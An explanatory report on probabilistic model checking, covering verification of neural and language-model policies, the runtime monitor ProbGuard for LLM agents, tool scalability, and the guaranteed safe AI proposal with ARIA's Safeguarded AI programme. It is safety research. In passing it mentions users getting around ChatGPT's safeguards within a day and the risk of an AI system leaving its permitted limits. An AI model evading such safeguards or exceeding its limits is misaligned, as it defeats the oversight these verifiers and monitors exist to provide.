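SHARP's error guarantee is weak for probabilities. Evangelidis and colleagues prove that the error is at most (ε + η)/α, where ε is the precision within each block, η is the largest remaining mismatch at the boundaries, and α is the smallest probability that a step ends the run. In the warehouse models, α is 0.0005, and the experiments allowed a mismatch of 0.001, so the bound is about 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The measured results on a smaller warehouse were much closer, differing from PRISM's by less than one millionth. But a safety claim would need a much stricter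 limit on the mismatch, which would probably require more solving.

### Parts that interact at every step

SHARP was about a hundred times slower than PRISM on the wireless network, though its answers were still correct. The network's three stations share the state of the radio channel, so updating the values in one block changes those in the others, and SHARP has to solve the same blocks repeatedly. Evangelidis and colleagues recommend the method for models in which most transitions stay inside a block, and ordinary value iteration for tightly coupled protocols.

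Rooms are a favourable case because the robot is in only one of them at a time, so their numbers of states add up, and 1,000 rooms with 100 states each have only 100,000 states in total. Routers on a chip all hold and forward packets at the same time, so their numbers of states multiply, and ten routers with 100 states each have up to 10²⁰ joint states. Dividing these joint states into blocks also leaves many states through which the system can pass from one block to another, because almost every step changes several routers at once.

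A modelling language can still describe such a system part by part. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a 2026 study of modular networks on chips by Waddoups and others as an example of a model that depends on language features for this, namely resizable arrays and user-defined data types. Among probabilistic model checkers, only mcsta supports these features. They keep the description short but don't by themselves reduce the number of joint states.

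## A learned policy checked in its environment

The algorithms so far search for the best or worst policy, so they have to consider every action. An engineer who has already trained a controller wants to know only how that one policy behaves in a given environment. This also shrinks the model, because fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain, called the induced chain, that contains only the states the policy can reach. In the five-state example, a policy that picks b in state I never enters T, so the induced chain omits T.

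The difficulty is now the policy itself. Many trained controllers are neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple units whose numerical weights are set by training. A tool has to evaluate the network in a state to find out which action it takes there. If there are infinitely many states, the tool has to bound the network's choice over whole regions of states.

### Querying the network in every state

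COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to Storm, builds the induced chain as follows:

1. Give the initial state to the network and take the action with the highest output.
2. Add the possible successors of this action, with their probabilities from the MDP.
3. Repeat for each new state until no more appear.
4. Pass the finished chain to Storm.

COOL-MC uses only the network's output, so the network can have any size and structure. If the network picks an action that isn't available, COOL-MC takes the first available one in alphabetical order. The result therefore applies to the network together with this rule.

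Some networks return a probability for each action. Gross and Spieker handle these in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* by multiplying the policy's probabilities by the environment's and adding the products that lead to the same state. In their example, the policy chooses up with probability 0.3 and down with 0.7. Up leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, and down leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. The chain therefore moves to B with probability 0.06, to C with 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52, and to D with 0.42.

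They compared this with a chain that follows only the likeliest action in each state, and with the whole MDP without any network.

| Game | Hidden layers | Likeliest action only | All actions of the policy | Whole MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2 × 64 units | 123 states, 2.5 s | 496 states, 11 s | 496 states, 0.06 s |
| Avoidance | 2 × 64 units | 625 states, 1.5 s | 15,625 states, 1,325 s | 15,625 states, 2.0 s |
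| Crazy Climber | 2 × 1,024 units | 8,192 states, 146 s | 40,960 states, 1,313 s | 40,960 states, 0.4 s |

A policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can reach every state, so the chain is as large as the MDP. Building the chain took up to 3,000 times as long as building the MDP, mostly because of the calls to the network. Following only the most likely action in each state is much faster but can give badly wrong results. In Crazy Climber, it gives a collision probability of 0, although the actual policy collides with probability 1.

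Agreement with an optimal policy is also a poor substitute for checking the chain. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small networks without training. One network had to complete two taxi jobs without ever carrying a passenger while the taxi had less than 4 units of fuel. It picked an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. One wrong action is enough to cause such a failure if every run passes through the state where the network takes it. Two networks that chose optimally in only 39% of the states completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result.

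Gross then checked six networks written for two jobs on a model with three jobs. Four finished all three jobs with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two failures occur in states that are never reached in the two-job model, so the perfect score on that model did not reveal them. The models had at most 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units.

### Boxes of states

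When the variables are continuous, a tool can't query the network in every state. In 2020, Bacci and Parker published MOSAIC, an early method for this case. It divides the states into boxes and splits them until the network takes the same action everywhere in each box.

Suppose a tiny network controls the heater from the earlier room example. At d degrees above 20, it computes

y = max(0, d + 0.5) − max(0, d) − 0.3

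and switches the heater on if y is negative. The two terms with max are the network's units, of a common type called ReLU.

| Temperatures | Bounds on y | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 to 20.5 | −0.3 to 0.2 | undecided, split |
| 20 to 20.5 | 0.2 to 0.2 | off |
| 19.5 to 20 | −0.3 to 0.2 | undecided, split |
| 19.5 to 19.75 | −0.3 to −0.05 | on |
| 19.75 to 20 | −0.05 to 0.2 | undecided, split |

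The splitting continues around 19.8 degrees, where the network really switches, until the pieces reach a minimum size.

Bounding each unit separately can give loose bounds on y. On the box from 20 to 20.5, the first unit lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, which shows only that y is between −0.3 and 0.7. Bacci and Parker use a method that first finds which units are active throughout the box. Here both are, so d cancels out and y is exactly 0.2.

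The tool then builds an MDP whose states are boxes. The policy is fixed, but the real system could be anywhere in a box, so the MDP's choices are the pieces of the box. The maximum probability of failure over these choices is an upper bound on the system's probability of failure from any starting point in the box.

Randomness comes from faults, and in the experiments each action ran twice by mistake with probability 0.2. Suppose that switching the heater off lowers the temperature by exactly 0.3 degrees, and that the room must not fall below 19.5 degrees. From the piece between 20 and 20.5, the next box is 19.7 to 20.2 with probability 0.8 and 19.4 to 19.9 with probability 0.2. Part of the second box is too cold, so the tool counts the whole box as a failure, and its upper bound on the probability of failure in one step is 0.2. Only a room that starts below 20.1 can become too cold, though,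 so if the tool splits the piece at 20.25, the bound for the upper half falls to 0.

Bacci and Parker examined how likely a controller is to fail within 7 steps on two standard control problems, a pendulum with two variables and a pole balanced on a moving cart with four. The controller for each problem had three layers of 64 units.

| System | States in the abstraction | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 160,000, or 225,000 after 50 refinements | about 50 minutes |
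| Pole on a cart | 75,000 | about 30 minutes |

The upper bound was exactly 0 in part of the starting region for the pendulum and close to 0 in large parts of it for the pole. Seven steps are a short horizon for controllers trained on episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The method also gives no lower bounds, so a high upper bound is inconclusive.

### Predicates instead of boxes

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removed the limit on the number of steps for systems with whole-number variables. The method groups states by predicates, which are conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. States that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. The environment may still have choices of its own, and the result covers the worst of them and the worst starting state.

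To test whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most p, the algorithm takes five steps:

1. Start with a single predicate, which separates unsafe states from all others.
2. Include an abstract transition if at least one concrete state allows it and the network picks the matching action there. A constraint solver that can handle neural networks decides this.
3. Compute the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe abstract state. If it is at most p, the policy is safe.
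4. Otherwise, collect the likeliest abstract paths to an unsafe state until their total exceeds p, and check whether they can really happen under the policy. If they can, the policy is unsafe.
5. If not, add predicates that rule out the mistake, and return to step 2.

A path can be unreal because the system doesn't allow it or because the network would choose a different action. Even when the paths are real, the abstraction can wrongly add their probabilities if they start from different concrete states. Suppose two paths with probability 0.3 each leave the same abstract starting state, but one requires x = 1 and the other x = 2. The abstraction gives a total of 0.6, although no single start gives more than 0.3. Adding the predicate x ≤ 1 separates the two starts, and the policy then passes with a threshold of p = 0.5.

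Repeating the test with different values of p gives tighter upper and lower bounds on the worst-case probability. Vinzent and colleagues ran the tool on 32 cases from three planning problems, with 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each case. Every network had two hidden layers. In the block-stacking problem, blocks sometimes drop onto the table, and a state is unsafe if too many are on it.

| Problem | Units per layer | Bounds on the unsafe probability | Time |
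|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 h |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 h |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 h |
| Package transport | 16 | 0.1 to 1 | limit reached |

The tool finished 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of these, the lower bound on the policy's probability of failure was at least 0.95. The smallest upper bound for any policy was 0.19, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when failures are as rare as a safety claim would require. Rare failures may well be harder to handle, because analyzing paths was already a bottleneck. The tool collected more than 10,000 paths in eight cases, and six of those cases hit the limit.

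Vinzent and colleagues also encoded each network directly in the input languages of Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET, as an extra component of the model with a variable for the value of each unit. Almost every attempt ran out of time or memory. The only success was Storm's explicit engine on one case with six blocks. It took 180 seconds, while the new tool took less than 80. Some of the model checkers don't support real-valued variables, so the team gave them a rounded network, which may behave differently from the original. The comparison did not include COOL-MC, which leaves the network outside the model.

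Simulation is the remaining option for models that are too large for any of these methods. In deep statistical model checking, the network picks every action during the simulated runs, so the earlier problem of finding the worst policy disappears if the environment has no choices of its own. The drawback is the number of network calls. At 100 steps each, the 18,400 runs needed for an error of 0.01 take 1.84 million calls, compared with 40,960 for the full Crazy Climber chain.

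### Language models as agents

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers have applied probabilistic model checking to language models in three ways, which differ in what the Markov chain describes and where its probabilities come from.

**A language model as the policy.** Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended COOL-MC to describe each state in a written prompt and read the action from the language model's answer. The environment is an exact MDP, with nothing estimated from data. They tested five small open language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. On a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice, four of the five fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained network.

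The fifth policy never fell in, but its chain has only four states. A run from the start to the goal passes through at least seven, so this policy is safe only because it never reaches the goal. A safety claim about an agent therefore needs a second query that checks whether the agent does its job.

The chains had between 4 and 691 states, and the time went into generating answers. One model, which writes out its reasoning first, took more than four hours for 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed, so the model always gives the same answer in a given state. The result doesn't cover the other answers that the same prompt can produce in normal use.

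*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes LLMChecker, a tool that models text generation as a Markov chain. Each state is the text generated so far, and the transition probabilities come from the language model. At each step, the tool keeps tokens in order of probability, most likely first, until their total probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a limit. All other tokens lead to one terminal state. The user supplies a function that scores each text, for example for bias, and Storm computes the probability of reaching a given score.

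For Google's Gemma model, they suggest a threshold of 0.9 and a limit of three tokens. Ten generated tokens then give up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 texts. If the kept tokens cover exactly 90% at each step, these texts have a total probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The true probability of biased text could therefore be as high as about 0.65 even if the computed probability is 0. The result is exact for the truncated process, but a claim about the language model also requires the probability of the terminal states.

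*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds a Markov chain from recorded runs, without modelling the agent or its environment in advance. It reduces each moment to a list of yes/no facts (the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen) and counts how often one list follows another. In the paper's example, the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 of those times, which gives a probability of about 0.17. The tool also adds 1 to the count of every transition the domain allows, so that a transition missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.

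While the agent runs, PRISM computes the probability that it stays safe from its current state. If that probability is below a threshold, for example 0.86 when the threshold is 0.9, the tool adds a warning to the agent's prompt. For household agents in simulation, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% as many tasks as without monitoring. Halting the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agents completed fewer tasks than with warnings.

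These figures show that the monitor is useful, but not that its probabilities are right. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the number of observations that would guarantee a given error. It contains the square of a factor for how much small errors in the transition probabilities can grow. In their driving tests, where a conventional driving system replaced the language model, this factor was 10⁷ to 10⁸. Even for an error of 0.1, the formula requires roughly 10¹⁶ visits to each state. They used a weaker guarantee for driving, but their 30 runs per scenario were also well short of what it requires.

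The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts determine the probabilities of what happens next. If they include that the stove is on and the agent has left, but not for how long, the same state represents the situation after one minute and after nine.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents built on language models, defines an agent's state as its task, its memory and the history of its calls to external tools. If an agent has 20 possible tool calls and its next action depends on the last ten, an exact model would need 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, states for the history alone, and building the induced chain could take a query to the language model in each state.

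## How large the models are that tools can check

An exact model with 10¹³ states is far too large for any explicit engine. With five transitions per state at 12 bytes each, its matrix alone would take 600 TB. The matrix for a billion states would take 60 GB, which a large server can hold, but checking the model takes more than storing the matrix.

### What a billion states cost

**Storing the model.** An explicit engine stores an eight-byte probability and a four-byte column number for each transition. The file format UMB, which Andriushchenko and colleagues designed to match the layout that tools typically use in memory, also records where the transitions of each state and action begin. For a Markov chain with a billion states, interval iteration then needs about 84 GB:

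| Data | Bytes per state | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five transitions | 60 | 60 GB |
| Position of the state's first transition | 8 | 8 GB |
| Lower and upper estimate | 16 | 16 GB |

On this basis, a computer with 12 GB of memory could hold about 140 million states. An MDP takes another eight bytes per action. Beyond 4.3 billion states, four bytes are too few to number every state, so each transition takes more than 12 bytes.

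While a tool generates a model's states, it has to keep all those it has found in memory so that it doesn't store any twice. A state with ten variables of ten values each fits into 40 bits, so a billion such states could fit into 5 GB. Storm packs states in this way. The original engine of Momba, a Python library for working with such models, uses at least 16 bytes per variable, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues' report on the 2023 tool competition. A billion of these states would then take at least 160 GB, more than the finished matrix.

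Building a model also takes time. On the two largest models in their tests, Hahn and Hartmanns processed about 50,000 states per second, so a billion states took more than five hours. In the 2023 competition, the engines of Storm, Momba and the Modest Toolset had roughly similar speeds across 229 cases. A parallel version of Momba's engine was on average 9.1 times as fast as the same engine on one core. A user with many questions about one model can build it once and save it as a UMB file, because loading the file is much faster than rebuilding the model.

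Each Bellman update of the billion-state chain reads the whole matrix. If the computer reads 20 GB per second from memory, an update takes about three seconds, and 1,000 updates take 50 minutes. The number of updates depends on the model's structure, and even the tiny two-armed chain can need billions.

### Checking from disk

A disk holds much more than main memory but is slower to read. At 2 GB per second, reading the 60 GB matrix takes 30 seconds, so 1,000 updates would take more than eight hours.

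mcsta offers two ways to use a disk. By default it uses memory-mapped files, which the operating system loads piece by piece as the program needs them. A user can also supply a formula that divides the model into parts, and mcsta then analyses it part by part. This suits large models without much regularity, for which decision diagrams save little. For the 2019 competition, mcsta's developers switched off its disk methods on models with relatively small state spaces to save time.

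### The benchmark set and the competitions

The QVBS contained 78 models in 2020. Many have parameters, such as the number of processes, so the same model can have a few thousand states or many millions. The QComp competition therefore compares tools on instances, each consisting of a model, fixed parameter values and one property.

Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues describe the first competition in *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*. The participants submitted lists of challenging instances, and the organisers picked 100 of them, including 36 MDPs, 18 discrete-time Markov chains and 18 continuous-time Markov chains. Each tool had 30 minutes per instance on a desktop computer with 12 GB of memory. The organisers chose a modest machine partly so that tools that waste memory would fail.

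An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.1% of the reference value. The participants agreed to allow plain value iteration with a threshold of one millionth, so many of the correct answers had no guarantee. The two-armed chain was among the instances, and several tools got it wrong. PRISM reported an error instead, because it stops after 10,000 updates without convergence.

On the 43 instances that all four general-purpose model checkers supported, with default settings PRISM solved 39, Storm 37, mcsta 31 and ePMC 28. When the developers could choose the settings for each instance, Storm solved all 43 and PRISM 41. The developers had to try every engine in advance to find these settings, which an ordinary user wouldn't do.

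The reports for 2019 and 2020 give running times but no state counts. In other experiments, versions of the same protocols range from 104,576 states for `consensus` to 19.2 million for FireWire. A typical benchmark therefore probably has far fewer than a billion states.

*On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, reports on the 2020 competition, which used the same instances and computer but added separate tracks for different guarantees. The table shows results with default settings, and each row covers only instances that all the compared tools supported.

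| Required result | Instances | Storm | PRISM | mcsta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an exact method, with rounding as the only error | 67 | 45 | did not take part | 44 |
| Always within one millionth | 43 | 42 | 36 | 33 |
| Within one thousandth, without a guarantee | 41 | 41 | 38 | 30 |

The sound methods solved nearly as many instances as the methods without a guarantee, so on these benchmarks there was little reason to give up the guarantee. Storm, PRISM and mcsta gave no wrong answers in the second row's track. Exact methods solved a smaller share, and some of their answers were wrong. In the exact track, mcsta gave nine wrong answers and Storm gave three. mcsta ran value iteration until the numbers stopped changing, and rounding sometimes made them stop too early.

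Storm solved 86 of the 100 instances in the track without a guarantee. The simulator modes solved 27 instances, most in a few seconds, with an allowed error of 5% and 95% confidence, but only 19 when the error had to be below 0.1%.

The 2023 competition replaced the basic questions with ten categories of more advanced ones, six of which included experiments. The category for stochastic games had 16 instances with between 20,003 and 17.1 million states. Each tool ran on one processor core with 8 GB of memory and a limit of ten minutes. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, used decision diagrams to solve the largest game in 111 seconds, but without a guaranteed bound on the error. The largest game that any method solved with a guaranteed error of one millionth had 4.1 million states.

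### Large models by technique

The table lists large published results for each technique, though larger ones may exist. The competition reports give no state counts for mcsta's runs from disk.

| Technique | Model | States | Question | Time and machine | Proven error bound | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, in memory | `mer` | 26.6 million | Reachability | about 250 s | No | Brázdil and colleagues |
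| Explicit, in memory | `investors` game | 4.1 million | Reachability | 153 s, one core, 8 GB | Yes | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Decision diagrams | Several | over 10 billion | – | – | No | Kwiatkowska |
| Decision diagrams | `safe_nav` game | 17.1 million | Reachability | 111 s, one core, 8 GB | No | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Diagrams with state elimination | Sodium and chlorine | 1.0 billion | Long-run average | 5.2 hours, laptop with 16 GB | Not needed, apart from rounding | Hahn and Hartmanns |
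| Partial exploration | `mer` | 26.6 million | Reachability | 2.4 s | Yes | Brázdil and colleagues |
| Partial exploration | Genetic circuit | 2.5 million explored | Time-bounded reachability | 48 minutes | Yes | Jeppson and colleagues |
| Graphics processor | Ten queues | 1.0 million | Step-bounded reachability | over 100 times as fast as other tools, 11 GB card | Not needed, apart from rounding | Li and colleagues |
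| Solving in blocks | Warehouse | 1.05 million | Reachability | 41 s | Too loose to be useful | Evangelidis and colleagues |

### Why state counts mislead

The models with a billion states or more are very regular. The sodium model has about two transitions per state, so its matrix would take 24 GB, but Hahn and Hartmanns needed only 25 MB. They needed far more for the Crowds model, which is much smaller but less regular.

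Most of the billion states also didn't affect the answer. The long-run average number of sodium atoms was 24.025 with both 100,001 states and a billion. In a model of a wireless cell, the average number of calls was 70.0 with both 10,001 states and 100 million. These results show that a tool can process many states, but the questions didn't require so many.

The 2023 games show that a small model can be as hard to check as a large one. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested seven configurations of the tools. Only one, which used decision diagrams, solved the `safe_nav` game with 17.1 million states within ten minutes. The only one to solve the `ManyMec` game, which has 75,002 states, used an explicit engine and took 99 seconds.

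Benchmarks may also be easier than models from practice. PRISM automatically switches to decision diagrams for very large models. For the 2020 competition, its developers lowered the size at which it switches, because they expected the large benchmarks to suit diagrams better than typical verification problems do. Engineers with an irregular model therefore can't infer from a published record that a tool will handle a model of the same size. Running the tool on a small version of their own model and watching how time and memory grow is more informative.

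### How fast the limits have moved

The dated results don't show a steady rise in model size. Kwiatkowska reported models with more than 10 billion states in 2004, and no later result in the table is larger. Explicit engines handled 26.6 million states in the 2014 experiments of Brázdil and colleagues. In 2026, Matsumoto and colleagues used Storm on a circuit with 18.8 million states, and the run took 18 minutes. Neither of these last two groups was trying to set a record, so the figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

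The first two competitions used the same computer and the same 100 instances, so their results give a rough estimate of software progress. With default settings, mcsta solved 40 of 58 common instances in 2019 and 40 of 56 in 2020. Storm solved 45 in 2019 and 44 in 2020 with a fixed engine, but 51 when it chose the engine automatically. In that year, better use of existing algorithms helped more than new ones did, though one year is a short period.

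For explicit engines, the growth of memory gives a clearer estimate. A well-equipped workstation in 2000 might have had 1 GB, and Holtzen and colleagues used a server with 512 GB in 2021. That is nine doublings, or one every 2.3 years. If each doubling allows twice as many states, an explicit engine can handle one more yes/no variable every 2.3 years, or one more ten-valued variable about every eight years. In the poll of professors, the matrix for 11 professors fits into 1 GB and the matrix for 15 into 512 GB, so 512 times as much memory allows four more professors.

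A reduction that suits the model can achieve much more. In a model with twelve identical professors, merging equivalent states reduces the number of transitions by a factor of about 134,000. Memory would take 40 years to grow that much at the same pace.

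## The proposal to certify AI systems against a world model

Some researchers want calculations like these to decide which actions a powerful AI system may take. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, group several such proposals under the name guaranteed safe AI. They compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They argue that tests alone cannot make AI comparably safe, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

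### Three parts and their levels

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally with a level of risk that society has chosen. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI system meets the specification, to the extent that the world model is accurate. The AI's outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them.

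Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on its own scale, by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
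| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests from templates |
| 4 | Proven abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
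| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees.

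Probabilistic model checking can supply all three parts. The MDP is the world model, a PCTL formula is the specification, and the model checker is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL as a possible language. They also suggest representing people's behaviour as choices that the model leaves unexplained, because they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and readable. In an MDP, the maximum probability of failure over all policies covers everything the model allows people to do.

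Interval iteration reaches level 9 on the verifier scale, apart from rounding errors, but plain value iteration does not. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-made world models to reach level 4 or 5 on the world-model scale. An ordinary PRISM file comes with no proof that it follows from physics, so level 3 seems to fit it better.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched and first directed. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which set out the research area, includes COOL-MC and the 2022 review by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker in its reading list. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one funded team there uses PRISM to check AI tools for business processes. Another Oxford team wants safety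 guarantees for AI agents that coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid.

The programme has changed course since it began in mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifier. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for this purpose. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought models would soon have most of the necessary abilities without that work.

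Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that £18 million moved from machine learning to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. She adds that an early international agreement on deploying AI behind verifiers has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

The programme's applications now centre on cybersecurity. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects, with £22 million in total funding, that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first round continues to its scheduled end. Nora Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it.

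Software avoids much of the modelling problem because a program's code already defines what it does, apart from hardware faults. Most proofs about software also give a yes-or-no result rather than a probability. The new projects may therefore produce useful guarantees without showing whether anyone can build a probabilistic world model of a hospital or a power grid.

Dalrymple has become less hopeful about timing. In January 2026, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told *The Guardian* that the science that would let people rely on advanced AI systems would probably not arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He saw controlling and limiting the damage as the next best option.

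### Three hundred yes-or-no variables

Suppose a world model describes a power grid with 100 lines, using three yes-or-no variables per line to record whether it is connected, whether it is overloaded and whether it is under repair. The 300 variables allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. Storing one state per atom would take about 20 billion times as many atoms as the observable universe contains (roughly 10⁸⁰).

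Some combinations cannot occur, because an overloaded line must be connected and a line under repair must be disconnected. Each line therefore has four possible conditions instead of eight, which leaves 4¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁶⁰.

The published records are far below this, since even 10 billion states correspond to only about 33 yes-or-no variables. If memory keeps growing at its past rate, an explicit engine that handles 30 variables now would take about 620 years to reach 300. A grid with 100 lines is also small. The number of states in a model of a million household devices, each either on or off, would have 301,030 digits.

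### What shrinks the model

A substation with ten lines has 4¹⁰ states, about a million, which any of the general tools could store. One with twenty lines has about a trillion. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Guaranteed Safe AI*, co-author Ben Goldhaber describes the aim as a calibrated estimate for one specific area, like power infrastructure, such as a one-in-a-million chance that an AI system leaves its permitted limits.

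Researchers have checked language models exactly only in domains that are much smaller still. The largest chain that Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb built in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* had 691 states, fewer than ten yes-or-no variables can produce. Their method requires a policy without memory and an environment written in the PRISM language. In the taxi task, the language model saw only the taxi's coordinates and fuel. The August 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives *ProbGuard* as its example of probabilistic model checking for agents, and that tool also works with a small chain.

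**Abstraction and loose bounds.** A specification often needs only part of what a model records. Suppose the operator wants the probability of a blackout within 24 hours to be below 1%, and a blackout means that three lines are out at once. An abstraction can then keep only the number of lines that are out. Engineers supply an upper limit on the probability that one more line fails within the next hour:

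| Lines out | Probability of another failure, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | blackout |

If at most one line fails per hour and no line returns to service, a blackout within a day requires failures in three different hours. There are 2,024 ways to choose three hours out of 24, and each has probability at most 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one millionth. The probability of a blackout is therefore at most about 0.2%. Ignoring repairs can only overestimate the risk, and the real probability may be a hundred times lower, but 0.2% meets the requirement.

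The model now has four states instead of 10⁶⁰, and most of the difficulty is in justifying the table. Someone has to prove that none of the 4,950 possible pairs of failed lines raises the probability of a third failure above 0.1. Checking the pairs is easy, but the limit must also hold for every level of demand and every kind of weather.

**Composition.** If a tool can check ten regions of ten lines each separately, it has ten million states to check in total. This works if the regions influence each other only through a few quantities, such as the current on a connecting line. Each region's proof then assumes limits on those quantities, and the neighbouring regions' proofs show that the limits hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes among its priorities methods for building systems from verified parts, starting with the hardware. In a real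 grid, the failure of one line shifts current onto many others within seconds, so the limits may be hard to find.

**Short horizons.** Over a year, the four-state model allows a blackout probability above 0.999, which gives almost no information about the real grid. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. The grid operator could renew the certificate every morning after confirming that all the lines are working.

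This makes each calculation easier, but the daily risks still add up. A bound of 0.2% per day allows a risk of up to 74% per year. If society accepts a 1% chance of a blackout per year, each daily bound has to be below 0.003%, about 75 times stricter than the one the four-state model gives.

### The dispute over feasibility

Dalrymple's post *A list of core AI safety problems*, on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives the solution he hopes for to each problem. One problem is that an AI system may behave well wherever developers have tested it and badly elsewhere. He proposes proving statements about all states, with "guaranteed probabilistic bounds via stochastic model checking", another name for probabilistic model checking.

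A commenter doubted that this was feasible even in principle, because a world model would have far too many states and actions for a tool like COOL-MC, which queries the network in each state it reaches. The tool would have to either stop when its time runs out and miss some states and actions, or group states together, in which case its result would depend on the quality of the grouping.

Dalrymple replied that sound bounds are possible in finite time, even for a model with uncountably many states, and gave "interval MDP abstraction" as the search term. The bounds might be too loose to justify confidence in a policy. In that case the policy would never leave the isolated computer running the AI system, so the project would fail without causing a disaster. But he did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He thought that the search for a proof would need powerful AI, and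 that the hard part was a framework for building world models from components.

The results in the earlier sections show that a guarantee can hold even when states are left out or grouped, contrary to the commenter's view. Partial exploration leaves states out and still gives a valid interval, as it did for the Zeroconf protocol. An interval MDP groups states and is also sound, and a poor grouping only widens its bounds.

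But the kind of failure Dalrymple calls a "flop" has also been documented. IntervalMDP.jl gave lower bounds of 0 or almost 0 for the heating system and the vehicle, which have seven variables each. Both results were sound, but a verifier that relied on them would reject every controller, even good ones. A world model of the kind the proposal needs would have far more than seven variables, and developers would have a reason to do without a verifier that never approves anything.

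So Dalrymple is right that the bounds can be sound, and the commenter is right about the size of the models. What remains in dispute is whether AI can find proofs that avoid listing the states. Dalrymple expects these to be certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. One kind assigns a score to every state. In the grid example, the scores could be:

| Lines out | Score | Largest expected rise per hour |
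|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 × 0.901 ≈ 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.901 | 0.01 × 0.090 = 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.991 | 0.1 × 0.009 = 0.0009 |
| 3 (blackout) | 1 | – |

The score starts at 0 and rises on average by at most about 0.0009 per hour, so its expected value after 24 hours is at most 0.022. A blackout gives a score of 1 and no score is negative, so the probability of a blackout is at most 2.2%. This bound is ten times the earlier 0.2% and too high to meet the requirement. A score that also depended on the number of hours left could prove the 0.2% figure.

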